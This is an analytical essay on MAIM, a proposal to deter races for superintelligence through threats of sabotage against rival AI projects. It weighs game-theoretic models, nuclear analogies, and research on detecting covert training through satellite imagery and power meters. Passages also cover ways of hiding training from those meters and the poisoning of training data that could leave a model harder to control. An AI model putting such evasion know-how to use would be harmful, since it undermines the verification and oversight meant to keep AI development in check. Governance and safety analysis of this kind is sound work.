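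Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a determined rival would have to spend heavily on hardening, even if nobody ever attacked it, which would leave less for research. The equal-cost objection leaves out this cost of racing. If hardening cost more than 10 and gave no protection, it would wipe out the advantage of racing in the example. But a state would not pay for hardening that gave no protection. Suppose hardening costs 15 and cuts the chance of being stopped from 90% to 70%. Racing is now worth 30 minus 15, or 15, compared with 10 before. The state progresses more slowly because it spends money on hardening instead of chips, but it has more reason to keep racing.

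Slowing a racing state has some value because it gives other states time to catch up, negotiate or prepare, but it might also leave them with worse options later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum feared that a hardened project could be attacked only with missiles, and a rival that had spent years under threat of cyberattack would be closer to that position than one that had never been threatened.

Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its project and refuses to negotiate despite these intermediate steps, other states will have ample confirmation of its "belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps", which they don't specify. They are too confident in this inference. Refusing to negotiate is better evidence of belligerence than hardening, because a government might harden its datacenters out of fear of sabotage, or to keep out thieves and terrorists,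 as Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend up to a point.

The extra penalty probably has to come from these unnamed steps. Hendrycks and Khoja say they don't believe a state would make a bid for dominance whatever the consequences if it expected such a robust response, and with a large enough penalty they would be right. But the racing state would have to believe that its rivals would do something severe, against a hardened target, at the risk of war, which brings back the doubts about capability and credibility. Hendrycks and Khoja make a good case that rivals could sabotage today's datacenters, and a weaker one for the hardened projects that the later steps would target. They say less about how large a penalty anyone would be prepared to impose.

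## Does the comparison with nuclear deterrence hold?

Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is unlikely, because retaliation would be so destructive. Suppose a surprise attack were worth 100 to the attacker and retaliation would cost it 10,000. Any chance of retaliation above 1% would make the attack a bad bet. MAIM usually threatens only the AI project, so rivals have to be much surer of carrying out the threat. The two regimes differ in other ways too:

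| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What does a state stand to lose? | Its cities and most of its people | Its AI project, and perhaps more on the top rungs of the ladder |
| When does the other side act? | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Can the state that is hit strike back? | Yes, and deterrence depends on it | Yes, which may discourage the sabotage |
| Can it identify the attacker? | Almost always | Easily after a missile strike, perhaps never after covert sabotage |
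| How sure is the result? | Near-certain devastation | Uncertain, and perhaps only a delay |

In April 2025, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, checked MAIM against seven features that they think made MAD work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious red line, the victim can see it coming, and it knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons will survive for it to retaliate, and the retaliation will almost certainly get through. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They thought MAIM lacked the red line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding, and were unsure about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja later said that the doubts about retaliation and attribution did not apply to MAIM at all.

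### Retaliation

MAD depends on retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that a state could count on retaliating in a conflict over AI, since nobody knows whether future AI-enabled attacks could break through its defences. A commenter on their essay, who referred to what "we discuss" in the paper, thought they had misread the proposal, because MAIM concerns the sabotage of AI projects, not attacks that AI systems carry out, and a state that loses a datacenter can normally still sabotage its rival's.

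This is a good answer, but the racing state may also retaliate against whoever sabotages it, and that threat weakens MAIM by discouraging sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which warned that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Washington could strengthen the threat by committing in advance to massive retaliation for any maiming attack. The commenter called this "effective hardening" and thought it plausible, though destabilising.

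Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same sort of American threat for a different purpose. Generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a cyberattack that did enough damage to critical infrastructure, and no rival seems willing to test how much is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja take this as evidence that deterrence can work without a precise red line. But if a vague threat has helped protect the American power grid, a similar one might protect American datacenters and deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on. However, a government that expects a rival's superintelligence to end its independence has a much stronger reason to take the risk, whereas no government needs to black out the American grid to survive.

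The nuclear threat could also make minor sabotage safer. Under what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, two nuclear powers that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight smaller conflicts. Espionage and covert interference with a training run seem small enough to qualify. Missile strikes on datacenters probably don't, and it is hard to say in advance whether a major cyberattack would.

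### Attribution

Wildeford and Delaney worry that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns, making it easy to deny responsibility for an attack. In an extreme case, a swarm of autonomous AI systems might attack with no clear operator to punish. The commenter again replied that MAIM is not about attacks by AI systems, and that a physical strike on an AI project has an identifiable source. But most of the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer would be covert, so they still need to explain how a state would identify its attacker.

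Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't require attribution. If a state expects sabotage to ruin its project, it has a reason not to start, whoever the saboteur is. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which discourages an action by making it unlikely to succeed. MAD is deterrence by punishment, which requires the victim to know who attacked.

MAIM's proponents are right about the decision whether to race. However, they also want early sabotage to work as a warning, and an anonymous attack is a poor way to communicate. A developer whose training run fails might blame a bug. Even if it found evidence of sabotage, it might not know which government objected or what that government wanted. A third country could also sabotage an American project and leave evidence pointing to China. The saboteur could privately admit what it had done, but it would then lose the protection from retaliation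 that anonymity provides.

### Does MAIM have a stable outcome?

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), both sides holding back is a Nash equilibrium.

One early critic argued that MAIM does not settle into any Nash equilibrium. The critic modeled a game in which each state can develop AI moderately, race for superintelligence, or attack its rival's project. In this game, racing always beats moderation because winning might bring an unlimited payoff. The critic added that sabotage, unlike nuclear retaliation, is uncertain, and that states differ in their ability to carry it out, whereas a nuclear weapon has roughly the same effect on any city.

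The argument doesn't work as stated. If racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, then both sides racing is a Nash equilibrium, and the objection should be that this equilibrium is a bad one. The result also depends on treating the payoff from winning as unlimited. If the prize is infinite, even a tiny chance of winning justifies any finite risk, so no threat can deter anyone. MAD would also fail against a government that placed infinite value on a successful first strike.

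The bigger problem is that the critic treats attack as a choice that each state makes without waiting to see what its rival does. MAIM is a conditional threat, in which a state holds back if its rival does and sabotages the rival if it races. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that State A decides whether to race and State B then decides how to respond:

- If A holds back, both get 3.
- If A races and B lets it win, A gets 10 and B gets −10.
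- If B sabotages A successfully, A gets 0 and B gets 1, because the confrontation has a cost.
- If the sabotage fails, A gets 10 and B gets −12, because B has now angered the winner.

| Chance that sabotage works | B's best response to a race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 15% | Let A win | Race |
| Between about 15% and 70% | Sabotage | Race anyway |
| Above 70% | Sabotage | Hold back |

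If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, racing gives A an average of 2, less than the 3 it gets by holding back. B would average −1.6 by sabotaging, much better than the −10 it would get by letting A race, so A should believe the threat. Restraint is then a Nash equilibrium. If the chance is 50%, B would still sabotage, but racing gives A an average of 5, so A races and the two end up in conflict.

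The middle row is the most dangerous because the threat is believable but doesn't deter. The cut-offs depend on numbers made up for the example, but hardening or distributed training could move the states from the bottom row into the middle one. The critic's point about unequal capabilities also matters. If the United States could sabotage Chinese projects 80% of the time and China could sabotage American ones only 50% of the time, the threat would restrain China while the United States kept racing.

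Whether restraint is stable therefore depends on the payoffs, which people who model the AI race disagree about. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) contrasts the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma with a more recent view, held by Katzke and Futerman among others, that it is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma both states prefer mutual restraint, but each will race if it expects the other to.

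### Why shared danger may not restrain a race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a more careful reason to doubt the nuclear parallel. In a nuclear standoff, a government that waits survives, so the possible catastrophe counts only against attacking. The worse it would be, the more a government would have to gain before it attacked. In a race to AGI, a government that waits may still suffer the catastrophe if its rival deploys a system that nobody can control. The catastrophe then counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

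Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of acting, p the chance that it goes well and D the harm from the catastrophe, and assume that the loser gets nothing. A state that deploys first expects pV − (1 − p)D − I. If it waits and its rival deploys instead, it expects −(1 − p)D. The difference, pV − I, does not depend on D, so a state will deploy whenever V is greater than I/p. In the nuclear case, waiting is worth about 0, so a state attacks only if V is greater than (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

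Suppose I is 10 and p is 0.5. If the loss from the catastrophe is 100, the nuclear threshold is 120. If the loss is 1,000, the threshold rises to 1,020. The threshold for deploying AGI is 20 in both cases.

The result assumes that if the first state waits, the rival will deploy with the same chance of disaster. Tan's model applies to a race that is already under way. For states that have not yet started racing, Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a different conclusion, that mutual restraint becomes a stable Nash equilibrium when the harm from misaligned AGI (AGI that pursues the wrong goals) exceeds the advantage of being first.

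In Tan's model, each state can only wait or deploy, and cannot sabotage the other. However, Tan shows that a penalty that falls only on the deploying state does not cancel out, and so raises the threshold. Tan's example is a deposit that a developer would forfeit if it deployed without independent safety certification. The harm from sabotage also falls mainly on the state that races, so sabotage could in principle provide the restraint that shared danger doesn't. This weakens the comparison with MAD but gives some support to MAIM.

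### The reply that MAIM is pre-emption

Hendrycks and Khoja called the parallel with MAD "pedagogical", meaning a teaching device, and said the case for MAIM rests on features particular to AI. They described MAIM as pre-emption and compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They thought Wildeford and Delaney had judged it by the standards of retaliation.

Hendrycks had already given this reply in the launch month, when he told Frazier and colleagues that the acronym was mainly an allusion. But the launch material used the comparison for more than teaching. The original paper's abstract described MAIM as "resembling" MAD, and the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety called it "akin to" MAD. In TIME, Hendrycks and his co-authors used nuclear history as a reason to expect stability, writing that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly had given way to the stability of MAD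 and that AI might soon follow a "parallel deterrence dynamic".

That history is a poor guide to MAIM. The American monopoly ended because the Soviet Union built its own bomb, with the help of stolen designs, and the United States did not attack the Soviet programme to stop it. MAD came about once both sides had the weapon, whereas MAIM is supposed to stop either side from getting it. The closest AI equivalent of the Soviet bomb might be a stolen American model, and Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal one if it wanted to. The commenter suggested that such a theft is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

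Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAD has worked even though real conditions have strained its assumptions about rational leaders, secure second-strike forces and overwhelming arsenals. They are right that no deterrence regime should be expected to match its textbook version. But MAD can tolerate large departures from its assumptions because even a small chance of retaliation is terrifying. MAIM has less room for error, and in the example above restraint collapses once sabotage works less than 70% of the time. The commenter conceded that poor visibility and unreliable sabotage make MAIM less stable than MAD, but didn't see either as a serious problem while security was terrible and there were few frontier datacenters.

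### Judging MAIM as a policy of pre-emption

If MAIM is pre-emption, its supporters cannot cite the decades without nuclear war as evidence that it would work. MAD succeeds when nobody carries out the threat. Governments practising pre-emption may have to attack, perhaps several times, and each time the victim will decide whether to escalate. Pre-emption also becomes preventive war if a government strikes early because it fears waiting too long.

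Sabotage could also make an AI system more dangerous. The Modern War Institute's article warns that poisoned data or false signals might damage the safeguards that keep a superintelligent system under control. Its author was mainly concerned with AI linked to nuclear forces, but MIRI's researchers list poisoning a rival's training data as a form of sabotage. An attacker trying to ruin a model might instead leave it working but harder to control. Cold War planners worried about accidental launches, but they did not face the risk that a damaged missile would develop its own goals.

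The same article points out that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the nuclear programmes. A threat against an AI project therefore has to work through a government that may not fully control the developer, or may not know how far its work has progressed. This is a bigger problem for the United States than it was during the Manhattan Project.

Pre-emption has one advantage over MAD as a standard, because it doesn't have to last as long. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a regime they can verify. A regime with a 5% chance of failing each year would have about a 77% chance of lasting five years but only a 13% chance of lasting forty. A regime too fragile for the Cold War might therefore be good enough for a short transition. The yearly risk would probably rise, though, because governments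 would become more frightened, and their AI projects harder to sabotage, as superintelligence got closer.

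## Could rivals see each other's AI projects well enough to act in time?

A government can sabotage a dangerous AI project only if it knows the project exists, recognises the danger and still has time to act. In his August 2025 article for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argued that the United States and China would often fail to meet these conditions. He still considers MAIM a necessary starting point and thinks it could work if its supporters fixed this weakness.

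Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded part of the point, since their own classification of problems implies that knowing whether to attack an AI project would be harder than attacking it. They distinguish technical problems, which have clear criteria for success, from "wicked problems", which are open-ended and produce new difficulties with each attempt to solve them. They class preparing cyberattacks on datacenters as a technical problem, but monitoring rival AI projects and keeping verification up to date as AI changes as wicked ones.

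### What a rival can watch

The proposal relies mostly on monitoring computing power, chips and datacenters, which Arnold calls the "big three". These are hard to hide because they are large and expensive, but their purpose can be ambiguous. Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and Washington mistaking this for a surge towards superintelligence. A country might also make great progress without buying anything unusual, through better algorithms, new model architectures or more efficient ways of learning from data.

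Arnold's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers had spent on comparable models. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. This shows that analysts can misjudge even a company that publishes its model openly. The episode is weaker evidence that they would miss a bid for superintelligence, because R1 caught up with the leading American models but did not pass them.

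Later work supports Arnold on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), by a MIRI researcher, cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two major models came from work that used less computing power than eight H100s provide. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a yardstick for AI computing power.) Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer still has to test them on far more chips before they produce a leading model. Watching datacenters may therefore reveal a small team's discovery eventually, though the warning would come late.

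Arnold proposes tracking many more signs, including algorithms, architectures, data methods, scientific talent and energy, and setting clear thresholds for action. He says little about how an outsider would observe an algorithm. An intelligence service would probably have to recruit someone who knew about it or steal the code, and Arnold warns that such spying could inflame the rivalry. A spy who can see how far a rival has got can often also take what is needed to catch up, so the rival has reason to treat monitoring as theft. Each side would also want to mislead the other. Arnold expects that a state in the lead might spread false information to make its progress look slower and protect itself from sabotage.

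### Too fast and too scattered

Even good warning signs are useless if they appear too late. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days, a pace that espionage and inspections could hardly match. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond. Even if they are right, a government that thought a fast takeoff was possible might not dare to wait.

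*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says rivals must be able to detect and respond to dangerous development in less than the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to move secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. A government that needs three months each to gather evidence, argue about it and prepare an attack could act in time if breakout took twelve months, but not if it took six. Breakout would be especially short if a country only needed to train a model it already had a little further, and there might be no large new training run to notice.

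AI development may also be spread out. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several sites, and more in Europe. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that AI-assisted verification could help once development became less centralised, but Arnold objects that the tools did not exist and might arrive only after a country had passed the critical thresholds.

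He thinks China has the easier job for now, because American and allied labs have weak security, while an authoritarian state can watch its own people much more closely. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (2025) gives some support to the point about weak security. It covers a report warning that outsiders could steal or spy on the models in America's top datacenters, or disable the datacenters for months with fairly cheap attacks. Many Chinese developers publish their models, which helps American analysts, but a published model shows only what a company has finished, not what it is training now. Washington would therefore probably make more mistakes about China than Beijing would about the United States.

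### Missing a dangerous project and attacking a harmless one

A government watching a rival could miss a dangerous project, which Arnold calls a false negative, or raise the alarm over a harmless one, a false positive. He fears a false negative would let the rival gain superintelligence unopposed, and a false positive would set off sabotage, retaliation and escalation.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when monitoring is quite good. Suppose a government is watching 1,000 suspect projects, 50 of which are dangerous. If its monitoring catches 80% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will produce 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

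- Of the 50 dangerous projects, it flags 40 and misses 10.
- Of the 950 harmless projects, it flags 95.
- It raises 135 alarms, and 40 of them are correct, or about 30%.

Most alarms are false because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones. An official told that the system "catches 80% of dangerous projects" could easily think that an alarm is 80% likely to be right.

Whether the government should act on such an alarm depends on how much worse it thinks missing a dangerous project is than attacking a harmless one. If sabotage always worked, attacking on every alarm would stop 40 dangerous projects but also hit 95 harmless ones. That is justified if the government thinks a missed project is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a mistaken attack. If it thinks a missed project is 100 times as bad, it should also attack the 865 projects that raised no alarm, to stop the 10 dangerous ones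 among them. This policy is absurd, but it follows from treating a rival's superintelligence as the end of national independence and a mistaken attack as a minor embarrassment. The best reason for restraint is that a mistaken attack on a nuclear power could also be a catastrophe.

Watching more signs, as Arnold proposes, can reduce either error, but reducing both at once is hard. The table adds a second check that is as accurate as the first, with independent errors.

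| When the government raises an alarm | Dangerous projects flagged (of 50) | Harmless projects flagged (of 950) | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the project | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both checks flag it | 32 | 9.5 on average | 77% |
| Either check flags it | 48 | 180.5 on average | 21% |

Requiring both checks makes alarms much more reliable, but the government misses 18 dangerous projects instead of 10. The gain also depends on the checks being independent. A large cloud service would look like a training project in both chip counts and electricity use, whereas a well-placed human source might be able to tell the difference. The second check takes time, which Arnold thinks a frightened government may not have.

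Missed projects also weaken deterrence, because a state deciding whether to race will consider the chance that nobody notices. In the earlier example of States A and B, A held back only if B could stop more than 70% of attempts. If B notices 80% of attempts and its sabotage works 80% of the time, it stops only 64%, so A will race even though both rates are above 70%.

### The reply, and what outsiders could see by 2026

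Hendrycks and Khoja gave Arnold the same answer as Rehman and colleagues, that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They also thought that transparency and verification would reduce it, and that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept both. As examples, they named chip location checks and AI-assisted datacenter inspections, and they called recent research on how to carry these out "early yet promising".

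Outside researchers can already find big datacenters without anyone's permission. In *Google Omaha* (2026), an entry in its public directory, the research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, regulatory filings and knowledge of chips and cooling equipment to estimate that one Nebraska site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, the group also used land-use maps and gas turbine permits, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. But it labels its guess that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site "speculative". If the group can't be sure which part of Google uses a building in Nebraska, satellite images won't show whether a building in China is running a chatbot or an intelligence recursion. Intelligence agencies have better sources, but China publishes less than American regulators do.

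Smaller datacenters are harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites reliably detect datacenters drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Larger sites need distinctive cooling equipment, whereas a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt threshold rests on a single open-source study, whose classifier found every datacenter in its sample above that size and none below it. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner were actively hiding it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

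Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacenters worldwide above 10 megawatts, so the example's figure of 1,000 suspected sites is plausible if a government has to suspect every large one.

The seabed is a poor place to hide an AI project. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, note that deterrence, like a treaty, depends on being able to find a rival's computing power. They judge that a well-resourced state could train a frontier model underwater, but only with severe delays and extra costs, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted it about once every three hours. A working underwater site would be hard to spot by its heat, but the shipyards and cable-laying vessels needed to build it would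 be much easier to watch, which would give a would-be saboteur warning before any training began. Underground sites and datacenters disguised as ordinary industrial buildings are more likely hiding places.

Rivals could also learn about AI projects from the people involved in them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues' draft treaty with commentary, points out that a datacenter involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might talk. It treats interviews only as a supplement to other checks. Scher's later paper lists whistleblowers first among ways to find covert projects, and suggests paying them and offering their families asylum.

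### What a meter on site could add

Satellites show where a datacenter is, but a government deciding whether to sabotage it needs to know what the datacenter is doing. Two 2026 papers tested whether outsiders could infer this from electricity use without trusting the operator.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded five-second samples while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models and performed 25 other tasks. Their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed training by 28% to 69%. The software still detected three of them at least 99% of the time, and the hardest at least 98% of the time once they had added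 a rule for it. However, they tested only one chip, and the method needs a probe on the hardware itself.

A meter on a whole building's power supply would be more practical. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of large training runs, in which thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Their software tracks the rhythm as it drifts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them.

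They also tested eight ways of hiding training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step helped much. The most effective version hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but a test over a full day still caught 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, an operator who hid this way needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result. All of the power data were simulated because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. They also note that an operator could use batteries to smooth out the rhythm in power use unless the verifier put a meter behind the batteries.

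With 96% detection and 1% false alarms, the 1,000 suspects produce 48 correct alarms and an average of 9.5 wrong ones, so about 83% of alarms are correct. Detection at this level would also deter State A, because a rival whose sabotage works 80% of the time would now stop about 77% of attempts.

These figures are too generous, because the meter detects training and most training isn't dangerous. Suppose a fifth of the 950 harmless projects are training ordinary models. The meter flags about 182 of them, along with about 8 other harmless projects, so only 20% of its alarms are for dangerous projects. That is worse than the 30% at the start, even though the instrument is far better. The meter is useful if a state has promised not to train at a particular site or above a certain size, but Kimpson and colleagues say that measuring the size of a run would take a separate kind of measurement. The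 meter may help least with intelligence recursion, because thousands of AIs doing research would register largely as inference, apart from any models they were training.

Both methods also require access to the rival's datacenter, so they support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim about verification but don't help a government that has to act before any agreement exists. A state might refuse a meter for innocent reasons, such as protecting its models. Gargiulo and Kulp mention earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A slow meter on the building's supply would probably reveal much less than a fast probe on a chip, so it is easier to negotiate.

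### Is a regime that acts on observation more exposed?

Fear and bad intelligence would affect any race, but a government's response to a false alarm depends on its policy. In the late 1950s many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States responded mainly by building more missiles of its own. In 2003 it invaded Iraq partly because of mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. Under MAIM, governments would have to be ready to sabotage a rival's AI project on a warning, and governments that are ready to do this will more often attack because of mistaken intelligence.

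Missing a dangerous project may also do a state more harm under MAIM than in a race. A state that held back because it trusted its intelligence about a rival could be much further behind when the rival makes an unnoticed breakthrough than a state that had kept racing.

Covert sabotage, which MAIM prefers to missiles, makes it even harder for rivals to judge each other's AI projects. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised it, and that both sides might go to war expecting to win. Their warning is about races in general, but a regime built on secret cyberattacks would produce more of these surprises.

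The best defence of MAIM here is that its escalation ladder starts with espionage. A government following it would respond to a first alarm by gathering more intelligence, which raises the share of correct alarms from 30% to 77% in the table. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments would attempt sabotage whatever anyone recommended, the ladder could reduce the number of mistaken attacks. This depends on officials having time to check again, and doing so when they are most afraid.

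*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests gaining that time by making breakout slower. Countries could dismantle some datacenters and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and might have to delete any AI systems able to automate AI research. Satellites could confirm the demolition of a large datacenter, but governments could not easily confirm that a rival had deleted every copy of a model.

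## What would trigger sabotage, and how would safety researchers change the proposal?

Even a government that could see everything inside a rival's datacenter would have to decide what would prompt it to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues chose intelligence recursion as their main red line. In April 2025, David Abecassis argued in *Refining MAIM* that this was the wrong red line. MIRI published his essay in a series whose pieces represent only their named authors' views, but MIRI's governance researchers cited it a month later when they discussed what deterrence requires.

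### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis draws on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence and begins with the American effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. The unwanted action is a large-scale attack, and the red line is its start. The threat is some mix of military intervention and economic damage that Beijing would expect to outweigh the gains. He then lists seven conditions that a deterrence regime has to meet. The right-hand column summarises how well he thinks MAIM meets each one.

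| Condition | How MAIM does, according to Abecassis |
|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Badly, because dangerous abilities can come from ordinary AI development |
| The deterrer can monitor the line | Badly, at least without inspections |
| The deterrer can communicate the line clearly | Badly, because the proposal never defines it precisely |
| The deterrer can credibly carry out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage would probably only delay a project |
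| The deterrer is credibly willing to do so | Doubtful for open attacks, though the escalation ladder may help |
| The threat outweighs what the rival could gain | Doubtful, unless the threat extends beyond AI |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Mixed |

Abecassis considered the red line the proposal's biggest flaw. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a company that trains a model to program better will probably also make it better at AI research, even if it didn't intend to. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding security flaws. They can also make a finished model much more capable through further training, or by giving it tools and software that let it work on its own. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, partly by interpreting what it overheard the developers say.

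He also worried about "salami slicing", where a state moves towards a forbidden goal in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Russia and China have used this approach around Ukraine and Taiwan. AI companies could do the same without meaning to, because each new model speeds up their research a little more than the last.

Abecassis pointed to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as evidence that sabotage has limits. Although the attack succeeded, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips would be a harder target because they come in different designs and belong to different operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. Abecassis had also taken part in tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. The American and Chinese sides routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed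 both of them, but he had never seen sabotage stop AI development.

As he admitted, that is a small sample. The outcome of an exercise also depends on what its organisers assume sabotage can do, so it is weak evidence about real datacenters. Supporters who mainly want MAIM to buy time might be pleased with a steady slowdown.

The last condition gives MAIM its best chance. Governments are often cautious, and a leadership might avoid a project that was very likely to fail even if the expected payoff justified the gamble. But Abecassis thought that fear of a rival could make leaders take risks they would normally refuse. He added that private companies do most AI development. A government can therefore let a race happen by leaving its companies alone, and it may do so because it fears it would lose the lead by interfering.

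### Drawing the line at chips and computing power

Abecassis's main recommendation was to move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large datacenters. Rivals can monitor these far more easily than research. They would also have more time to respond, because a state that had only begun to gather chips would still be far from superintelligence.

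Hendrycks and colleagues want MAIM to permit ordinary AI development and deter only its most dangerous forms. Under Abecassis's version, the threat of sabotage would prevent all development of advanced AI, and he acknowledged that this would delay some of its benefits.

It would also be harder to introduce in 2026 than in 2025, because companies have already built very large datacenters. Threatening to attack unless a rival shuts down existing sites is what strategists call compellence. This is usually harder than deterring new construction, because the rival has to give something up in public. A line drawn above the largest existing sites would avoid this problem, but it would leave everyone with enough chips to do a great deal of AI research.

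He suggested combining threats with inducements, including credible promises to share the benefits of AI. The earlier calculation about racing gives a reason to think this would help, because a state that gains something by holding back needs a smaller penalty to deter it. He wanted research on how China's strategic culture, appetite for risk and technological priorities differ from America's. He also proposed studying why nobody was yet threatening or sabotaging AI projects, apart from imposing export controls, and what would make the United States or China start. Delaney's review later broke that question into separate premises.

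### MIRI's sabotage scenario

In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by MIRI's governance researchers, compared four ways the world might handle advanced AI. The researchers treat one of them, "Threat of Sabotage", as similar to MAIM. Its stability depends on breakout time and on how well rivals can see and sabotage each other's projects, but the researchers also thought the design of the escalation ladder was crucial. They wanted no large jumps in severity between rungs, clear ways to de-escalate, and emergency channels between governments.

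The safety researchers thought some agreements might have to come early, such as banning datacenters on submarines or in bunkers, or tracking the location of every AI chip before anyone had a secret stockpile. They also asked how rivals might deliberately expose their projects to each other, and what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

They preferred a different scenario. Countries would first build an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere. Eventually they would use it for a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades. The other scenarios were a US government project that races for superintelligence and a "light-touch" world in which private companies carry on much as they do now. The researchers rated how much risk each involved:

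| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |

They thought mutual sabotage was as likely to lead to war as an American race for dominance, but less likely to end with humans losing control of AI. They still called mutual sabotage "reckless and dangerous" and did not endorse it.

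These ratings are judgements, and they favour the Halt by assuming that countries have already managed to agree on it and enforce it. The researchers listed the difficulty of getting there separately, as a drawback. They conceded that a Halt was not politically possible at the time, so someone choosing what to do now would have to weigh its low risks against the rather small chance of achieving it. Threat of Sabotage needs much less cooperation, which the researchers listed among its advantages.

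Their strongest objection to MAIM, which doesn't depend on the ratings, is that it relies on rivals fearing each other. If the United States and China somehow convinced each other that neither would use AI to dominate the other, the motive for sabotage would mostly disappear, unless they also feared the technology. Yet both might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

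The scenarios overlap somewhat, though. The researchers thought that if rivals improved their monitoring and cut back their AI infrastructure to make sabotage threats more stable, the result would begin to look like an Off Switch. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for something close to this from verification, and Abecassis's earlier red lines would also be a step in that direction.

### How long would an intelligence recursion take?

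In a post on X that Abecassis quoted, Hendrycks gave the example of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as his red line. He expected this to take months, during which rivals could notice and disrupt it. Abecassis replied that others found it plausible that a recursion would move too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja described this objection as a claim that recursion might take days to weeks, although Abecassis had not given a figure. They answered that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt." METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, provides some outside support for months. Its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months.

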